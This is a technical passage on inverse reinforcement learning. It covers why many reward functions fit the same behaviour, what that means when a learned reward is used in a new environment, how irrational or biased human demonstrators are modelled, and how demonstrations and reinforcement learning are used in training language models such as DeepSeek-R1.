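Compared with the top row, the reward in the bottom row is 9 lower for going to B, 10 higher for leaving B, and 1 higher for each step the agent stays in B. If the agent leaves B on the next step, the differences cancel out, because a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. If it stays longer, the extra 1 per step makes up for the delay in receiving the 10. An agent with either reward therefore chooses B 80% of the time.

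Now suppose the switch in A breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in A. Both actions then lead to A, so only the immediate reward affects the choice. With the top row's reward, the agent still presses the switch 80% of the time. With the deposit reward, it presses the switch about once in 2,000 steps, because pressing still subtracts the deposit and the agent never reaches B, where the deposit would be returned. The preferred action changes when v(B) exceeds v(A) by more than 1.54, and we can't tell from the original behaviour whether it does.

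This is consistent with the 1999 result because the deposit is not potential shaping. It would be if it were deducted from the agent's reward on arrival in B, but the formula deducts it when the agent presses the switch. In the original task, pressing the switch always led to B, so the agent's behaviour there cannot show which of the two events triggers the deduction.

Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so an economist can't predict a new policy's effects just by extending old patterns of behaviour.

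### Using the reward where the demonstrator acted

The ambiguity does little harm if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove this for maximum causal entropy and for *Boltzmann rationality*, the behavioural model that Ramachandran and Amir used in Bayesian IRL. If the learner knows the model's parameters, the compatible rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they all rank the policies in the same order from any start state.

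An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward. The rewards that fit its behaviour agree on which policies are best, but they can rank the other policies differently, except in a task with one state and two actions. If a driver always takes route A, the learner can't tell whether B is better than C, which matters when A is closed. If A and B are equally good but the driver always takes A out of habit, the learner may also infer a reward under which B is worse. It has to see every optimal action to recover even the full set of best policies.

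### Why transfer has no guarantee

To find out how much the ambiguity matters elsewhere, Skalse and Abate defined a distance between reward functions. Their measure removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, scales each reward function to length 1, and then takes half the ordinary distance between them. Without the scaling, a tiny reward and its exact opposite would be close together even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. The distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

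They then consider a learner that infers a reward under one set of dynamics and uses it under another. For any demonstrator policy, some pairs of compatible rewards are at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, under the new dynamics. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators, even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state. It also holds when the discount factor changes instead, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches next.

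Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for landing in any of the three cells on the right and −1 for any of the three on the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both. If the grid stops being slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

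A small change in the dynamics can do as much damage as a slippery floor becoming dry. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time. Adding 100 to the reward for success and subtracting 900 for failure changes the average reward by 90 − 90 = 0, so the demonstrator's behaviour stays the same. If the success rate rises to 91%, the average changes by 91 − 81 = 10, enough to outweigh rewards of around 1. If the success rate rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, additions ten times as large would have the same effect. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't limit the size of these additions, so any change in the dynamics, however small, could have this effect.

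Discounting leads to the same problem. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop on the way, and we add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for going on from there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel. With 0.91, they lower the detour's total discounted reward by 1, or by 1,000 if both changes are 1,000 times larger.

These worst cases show that a bad reward is among those that fit, but not that an IRL method will choose it. A method that favours small or simple rewards is unlikely to produce a bonus of 100 and a penalty of 900 that cancel exactly. Skalse and Abate similarly note in an appendix that if the true reward probably belongs to a restricted set, such as simple or sparse rewards, and the learner chooses from that set, the inferred reward can be close to the true one with high probability. Whether this holds depends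 on the set, and they don't estimate how often transfer would fail in practice. In Fu and colleagues' moved-wall experiment, the inferred reward did transfer once they required it to depend only on the state.

### Watching under different conditions

Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can remove the ambiguity almost completely. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics, and the learner knows both policies exactly. If the two tasks differ in the right way, at most one reward fits both demonstrators, up to an added constant that no behaviour could reveal.

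In the two-state task, a second discount factor is enough. If the second demonstrator's discount factor is γ₂, the logarithm of its odds of choosing B is

1.39 − (0.9 − γ₂) · [ v(B) − v(A) ].

With γ₂ = 0.5, this demonstrator still chooses B 80% of the time if v(A) and v(B) are equal. If v(B) is 10 higher than v(A), it chooses B only 7% of the time, because the deposit is no longer worth paying.

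The two discount factors shouldn't be too similar, though. With γ₂ = 0.89, the same two rewards predict 80% and 78%. Suppose the learner knows the first demonstrator's policy exactly and wants to estimate v(B) − v(A) with a standard error of 1 when the true difference is 10. It needs about 100 of the second demonstrator's choices if γ₂ is 0.5 and about 59,000 if γ₂ is 0.89. Cao and colleagues give a general test for this, based on how sensitive the equations for v are to errors in the estimated policies and dynamics.

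The exact condition is that the equation

w(s) − γ E[ w(s′) ] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[ w₂(s′) ]

holds for all states and actions only if at least one of the functions w and w₂ is constant. Here γ₂ and E₂ belong to the second task. There is an equation for every state-action pair but only two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

More demonstrators don't help if they all act under the same conditions, because demonstrators with the same reward would then all follow the same policy. Assuming that two different people share a reward is also a strong assumption, so it may be easier to watch one person in two environments. In the example, the most direct way to learn whether pressing the switch itself affects the demonstrator's reward is to break the switch and watch what the demonstrator does. In earlier work, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and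 Satinder Singh found that observing optimal demonstrators in several well-chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant.

### Assuming more about the reward

If a second environment isn't available, the designer can restrict the reward instead. Suppose the reward in the two-state task depends only on the state. The demonstrator's preference for B must then come entirely from the value of being there, so v(B) − v(A) has to be 1.39/0.9 = 1.54. This fixes the reward up to a constant, with each step in B worth 1.54 more than a step in A. If the switch in A breaks, an agent with this reward is indifferent between pressing it and leaving it alone. The top row of the table favoured pressing it and the deposit reward favoured leaving it alone, so the same behaviour has led to three different answers.

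The recordings provide a partial test of this assumption. If the demonstrator went from A to B with probability 0.8 but stayed in B with probability 0.6, the two probabilities would imply different values of v(B) − v(A), so no state-only reward would fit.

Even a reward that depends only on the state can be ambiguous. In a game that alternates between "choice" states and "outcome" states, adding c to the reward in every choice state and subtracting c/γ in every outcome state leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, because after discounting, each subtraction cancels the addition before it. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics are deterministic or the actions are varied enough, the reward is identifiable exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. This condition makes precise the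 requirement in Fu and colleagues' theorem that the states be sufficiently connected.

A deadline can also help narrow down the reward function, because on the last step of a run the demonstrator's choice depends only on immediate rewards and any known final reward. If the reward function is the same at every step, the learner can work backwards from there. In the two-state task, runs of two steps are enough. However, the learner has to observe many runs, because the demonstrator's policy changes as the deadline approaches.

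If the reward instead changes during a run, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour, because every time step has its own v. *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) tests two ways to narrow the choice. One picks the reward function that changes at the fewest points in time. The other picks rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance.

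Their tests use a 25-cell grid and 50-step runs. In the transfer test, the agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell drifts over time. The researchers inferred rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, then optimised them in a grid with barriers and in one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. A higher score means the resulting policy better predicts the behaviour of an agent with the true reward.

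| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| From the reward with the fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| From an earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From maximum-entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The reward with the fewest features transferred almost perfectly. In the grid with barriers, both of the other inferred rewards did worse than keeping the old policy. However, the true reward consisted of two features, so the test favoured a method that looks for few features. The earlier method also received much less data, because it could not handle more.

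The assumption doesn't remove the need for data either. In a separate test of the method that minimises changes over time, the true reward changed five times during a run. The method found all five changes in every trial with eight million trajectories, but an average of 3.5 with one million and 1.1 with 200,000.

Restricting the form of the reward is not always enough to identify it. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution disappears if rewards can't depend on the next state. But both rewards in the two-state table depend only on the state and action, and they still differ on the broken switch. A restriction is also only helpful if the true reward satisfies it.

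### Keeping the whole set

A learner can also return the *feasible set*, which contains all the rewards that fit, instead of choosing one. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the set contains the rewards that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for every possible v. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the sets for other models of the demonstrator too. For an optimal demonstrator, the term log π(a | s) is replaced by 0 for the demonstrated actions and by any number less than or equal to 0 for the others. The set then has a free number for every state-action pair instead of every state, and it includes the zero reward.

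If all the rewards in the set favour the same action in a new environment, the learner can take it with confidence. Otherwise, someone has to decide how to act. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups:

- **Best case.** The learner uses any reward from the set and hopes that it is close enough to the true one. Most IRL algorithms that return a single reward do this.
- **Worst case.** The learner minimises its largest possible shortfall, as in PAGAR. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, every policy's largest shortfall is infinite. With a limit, the calculation is generally hard, and the resulting policy may be too cautious.
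- **Average case.** The learner gives each reward a weight and minimises the average shortfall.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so we can find the policy with the smallest average shortfall by optimizing for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the *reward centroid*.

The weights still have to be chosen. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies, since a reward drawn at random from that range may make one policy optimal more often than another. They therefore limit state values and action advantages instead of rewards, which gives every policy the same weight in the original environment but not necessarily in the new one.

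With these weights, the centroid for an optimal demonstrator is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other action in the states the demonstrator visits. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator who can reach every state, it is log π(a | s), up to scale and an added constant. The values of v are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. This is the top row of the two-state table, and an agent that maximises it will always press the broken switch.

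It is also the reward that unrestricted adversarial IRL produces, which Fu and colleagues had found could fail in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but argue that the reward is a reasonable choice for a learner with no further information. In their simulations, they reversed the effect of the arrow keys on a grid of 100 cells, so that "left" moved the agent right. Agents trained on the centroids mostly tried to return to states the demonstrator had visited and still press the same keys there.

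Unlike a copied policy, the centroid can guide an agent in states the demonstrator never visited, or around cells the agent is now forbidden to enter. Estimating it requires little more than counting the demonstrator's actions in each state. The method currently works only when there are few enough states to list in a table.

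## Demonstrators who do not act rationally

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, even when the learner knows how the demonstrator chooses actions to pursue a given reward. With a human demonstrator, nobody knows this exactly. People underestimate how long a task will take, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs, and these errors are systematic rather than random. The learner then has to infer both what the person wants and how the person chooses actions to get it.

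Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a demonstrator's behavior with a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A perfectly rational planner returns an optimal policy, while a realistic planner for a person includes all of that person's biases. The learner observes π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it. Someone who smokes every day, for example, may enjoy smoking and plan well, or may want to quit and plan badly.

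### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the person's whole policy, so observing that policy further would add no information. They then prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Three of the planner-reward pairs that fit are especially easy to construct from π. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

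| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do at every moment |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Dislikes everything they do, and always does what they dislike most |

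Any behaviour would maximise the zero reward. An agent maximising the greedy planner's reward would copy the smoker, and one maximising the anti-greedy planner's reward would avoid everything the smoker does.

A cautious policy doesn't protect the agent either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy, some reward function makes the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best policy) at least half the largest possible. The proof uses the reward function R with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. If the agent's policy falls x short of the best one under R, it is M − x above the worst. Switching to −R reverses the order of the policies, so the same policy then falls M − x short of the best. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2, and the learner can't rule out either R or −R because every reward function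 fits the behaviour.

If the demonstrator's behavioural model is known, watching them in a second environment could remove most of the ambiguity about their reward, because the model links their policies in the two environments. An unknown planner need not link them. A planner that ignores the reward can produce whatever the person does in both environments, so every reward still fits.

### Preferring simpler explanations

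Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reason as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward produces π, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
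2. A few more lines turn a program for π into a program for any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

A similar argument applies to opposite rewards. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is again π. Someone who pursues a goal sensibly therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always works against it, and the two descriptions differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

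The existence of a planner for every reward and the result on regret are theorems. The claims about complexity are also proved, but the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express steps such as negation in a few lines. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem, and in a contrived language the right pair could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones.

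The conjecture matters because a pair can be almost the simplest without being the simplest. Suppose the endorsed pair takes a million bits and steps 1 and 2 add 200. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,200 bits, but a learner that always picks the shortest program would still pick the endorsed pair if nothing shorter existed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair has to specify a great deal, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases. These points make it likely that the endorsed pair is complicated, but they don't establish that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy, since that program has to reproduce the same complicated behaviour. The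 argument about opposite rewards doesn't need the conjecture, because the difference in length is tiny and could be reversed in a different language.

### Why perfect prediction does not help

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for choosing between machine-learning models, does not help identify goals. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

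His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an agent imitate that person perfectly. To do better than the person, the agent needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He therefore says that the model of mistakes "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Predictive accuracy isn't enough to identify the right model of mistakes, because a model of someone who enjoys smoking and a model of someone who wants to quit but gives in can predict the same behaviour.

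Christiano also doubts that every person has a well-defined set of goals. He thinks progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doesn't expect this approach to work for designing a city or running a company.

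### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set from which a learner could infer the rest.

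One possible assumption is that the process behind a decision reveals its purpose. For example, suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. If Alice ran on a readable program, an observer could check whether it calculates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. With a person, the observer would first have to work out what the signals in the brain represent.

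Asking Alice what she wants is easier. A smoker who says "I wish I could stop" gives evidence that the smoking is a mistake. But answers are also behaviour, and Christiano's table already contains Alice's answer to every question anyone could ask her. Trusting what people say over what they do is a further normative assumption, and what they say can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change people's answers about their values, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

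A designer can also begin with tasks where the goal is known. If a chess player is trying to win, their losing moves show how they plan, and that knowledge may help to interpret their moves in a game with unfamiliar rules. This works only if the player plans the same way in both games.

### Modelling particular biases

Researchers who know which biases to expect can build them into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd).

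With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, because it multiplies the value by the same factor for each day of delay. Evans and colleagues distinguish *naive* planners, who expect to stick to their plans, from *sophisticated* ones, who foresee the change of mind.

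In an example from Evans and colleagues, a naive walker sets out for lunch at a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. A learner that assumed only random errors would have to treat the naive walker's turn or the sophisticated walker's detour as noise. Evans and colleagues instead used Bayesian inference to estimate the walker's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. If a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, for instance, the estimate also allowed for a walker who wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

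In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two days and went to the cafe by the longer route on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting favoured the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% chose the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. That result is consistent with both the program's answer and an even split. The walker had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard, and they say that finding an alternative is a priority for later work.

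A known bias can make a demonstrator more informative than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational demonstrator moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An overly optimistic demonstrator risks the hole to reach the larger reward. This advantage depends on knowing about the optimism, because the paper also found that a wrong behavioural model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

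The learner also has to know which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who has no real chance to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two fairly will infer that they prefer flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot believes they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of that reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so a designer who is unsure may be able to err in a safer direction.

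### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of choosing the biases in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once it predicts the demonstrator well, the researchers fix its weights and adjust the reward on a new map until the policy matches what the demonstrator did there.

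One method assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This isn't enough to identify the reward R, because a planner that minimises −R on every map fits the demonstrations just as well as one that maximises R. Two versions of the method therefore each add an assumption. The first assumes that the rewards are known on some maps and learns the planner from those. The second assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it first trains a planner network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

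The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids. Six chose the best action according to their own plans: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners that were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. The other six planned in the same ways but chose actions with Boltzmann noise. Each inference method was given 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward.

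| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from 7,000 maps with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned without known rewards, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| The same, with no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
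| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. The last two learned versions show that the inferred rewards were almost useless without the near-optimal start, even though the network had plenty of data.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did about nine points better than either learned planner, even though it included no model of the demonstrators' biases. With noisy demonstrators, the learned planners did far better. None of the demonstrators was a person. The method requires demonstrators to plan in the same way from one task to the next, and real people may not.

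### Models that are nearly right

No behavioural model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much error in the model a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward under which its behavioural model reproduces the observed policy. They ask whether this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or, less strictly, whether it has the same optimal policies.

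| Learner's model | Errors it tolerates if the full ranking must be right | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | None, and even a correct model can't recover the ranking | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong noise level | Any demonstrator whose most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | Some, but with no simple description |

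Suppose a driver's rewards for routes A, B and C are 0, −1 and −2. If the driver is half as noisy as a Boltzmann learner assumes, the learner infers 0, −2 and −4. These are twice the true rewards, so they still rank every policy correctly. Now suppose the driver takes A on 80% of trips and picks B and C equally often on the rest. The learner correctly infers that A is best, but assigns B and C the same reward, −2.08. It will recommend the right route while A is open, but if A closes, it will not recommend B over C, even though B is better.

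The weaker condition therefore allows many strange patterns of error, provided that the right action is the most probable one in every state. Temptation can break this condition. If the walker who prefers the cafe usually ends up in the doughnut shop, the most probable action is the wrong one, and a Boltzmann learner will infer a preference for doughnuts.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the weaker demand. For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can have a reward of 1 now or 3 in ten steps. The later reward is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.05, so they slightly prefer to wait. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99, and takes the immediate reward to be 1, can explain the choice with a later reward of only 1.16. At the person's actual discount factor, that reward is worth 0.40, so taking the 1 now is optimal under the inferred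 reward. Skalse and Abate note that they require the optimal policies to match exactly, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct results.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one, rather than asking whether the two match exactly. They represent the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities. They first show that, with continuous actions, the squared error in θ can exceed half of its largest possible value even when this divergence is arbitrarily small. But the proof uses a demonstrator whose probabilities differ from the model's only at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

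Their second result rules out these sudden changes by assuming that both sets of action probabilities are strongly *log-concave* in θ. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not switch them back. With c as the strength of this property, they prove that

average of ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence in the states the demonstrator visits).

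If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the average squared distance is at most 0.04, so the typical distance is at most 0.2. Because the bound is on the squared distance, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the limit on the typical distance by only a factor of ten.

In tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including some with human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, since a reward can be close to the true one and still rank a few policies differently. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one θ fits the data when the model is correct, which sets aside the ambiguity that exists even with a known planner. They give a simple navigation task where log-concavity fails. Their bound limits the error in the reward but not in the resulting behaviour, because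 a new environment can magnify a small difference between two rewards.

### Stating how bad the demonstrators are

A designer may be unable to say how a demonstrator errs, but able to say by how much. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use only this information. For each demonstrator k, the designer declares a limit ε_k, and the learner keeps every reward r that satisfies

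(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ ε_k.

With several demonstrators, the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all of these conditions. A new demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

The limits can rule out some of the degenerate explanations. A tight limit excludes the opposite of the true reward, because a good demonstrator would be close to the worst possible under it. The limits may also exclude a reward for copying one demonstrator, because another demonstrator who acts differently would fall too far short. But a constant reward satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random.

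They prove that the set can come close to the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no single demonstrator is near optimal. This requires that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and that some of the declared limits are close to their actual shortfalls. One experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. The true optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method, this shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours common behaviour and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal.

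A second experiment used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32% across tests with one to five demonstrators, below the 50% expected by chance.

The limits must come from a source other than the recordings. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation test. That test requires some other way to tell good behaviour from bad.

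## Demonstrations in the training of language models

Sun (2024) shows in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how a language model fits the same framework as a kart or a robot arm. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text. A trajectory is a finished answer, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the example answers, often a person or a stronger model.

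*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to predict each token of the example answers, so it is behaviour cloning with the log loss. The losses on the tokens add up to the log loss on the whole answer. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 1.02. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −log 0.36 is also 1.02. Sun uses this identity to show that copying token by token is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over whole answers to the model's.

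The dynamics of text generation are known exactly and contain no randomness, whereas a robot's designer has to estimate the dynamics or practise on real hardware. A language model can practise as often as its developer can pay for the computing, and can start again from any point in a text. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, conclude that methods such as GAIL, which need practice but no reward, can be used even when the demonstrator is unavailable. The reward is missing because adding a token to a text doesn't show whether the answer is good.

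Mistakes can still compound. A model that goes wrong at one token in 1,000 and never corrects itself gets through a 1,000-token solution without a mistake only 37% of the time. But a model can be trained to write that the last step was wrong and try another.

### Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

Developers commonly train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection, which is a kind of behavioral cloning where everyone who wrote the text is a demonstrator. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of the kind of answer the developer wants. In the last stage, the model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a network trained on people's preferences.

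The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and answer i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the method needs no critic, but it doesn't identify which step was wrong.

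If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The lock with 20 cells has the same problem. For a question that the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, 98% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. If fine-tuning on demonstrations raises the success rate to 10%, that share falls to 19%.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without demonstrations

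DeepSeek tested whether the fine-tuning stage is necessary by training R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

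For R1, DeepSeek went back to the same pretrained model and first fine-tuned it on several thousand demonstrations. Many of these came from R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without demonstrations. DeepSeek kept solutions that were correct and readable, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style.

R1 then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores are nearly two years old, but they show what each stage contributed.

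| Test | R1-Zero (no demonstrations) | R1 after first demonstrations | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

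The closest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was better at mathematics and science, while R1, which started from demonstrations, was better at programming and much better at following instructions. DeepSeek had suspected that human solutions would limit exploration, partly because people rarely write down how they checked their work. The mathematics scores are consistent with that but don't establish it, because the models' training also differed in other ways. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU hours, while R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning took 41,000 in total. R1 also had a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test.

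### Copying a strong model's solutions

A second experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* started from a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another learned only by imitating the 800,000 examples from R1's second round of fine-tuning, most of which were solutions to reasoning problems. Training a model on another model's outputs is called *distillation*.

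| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

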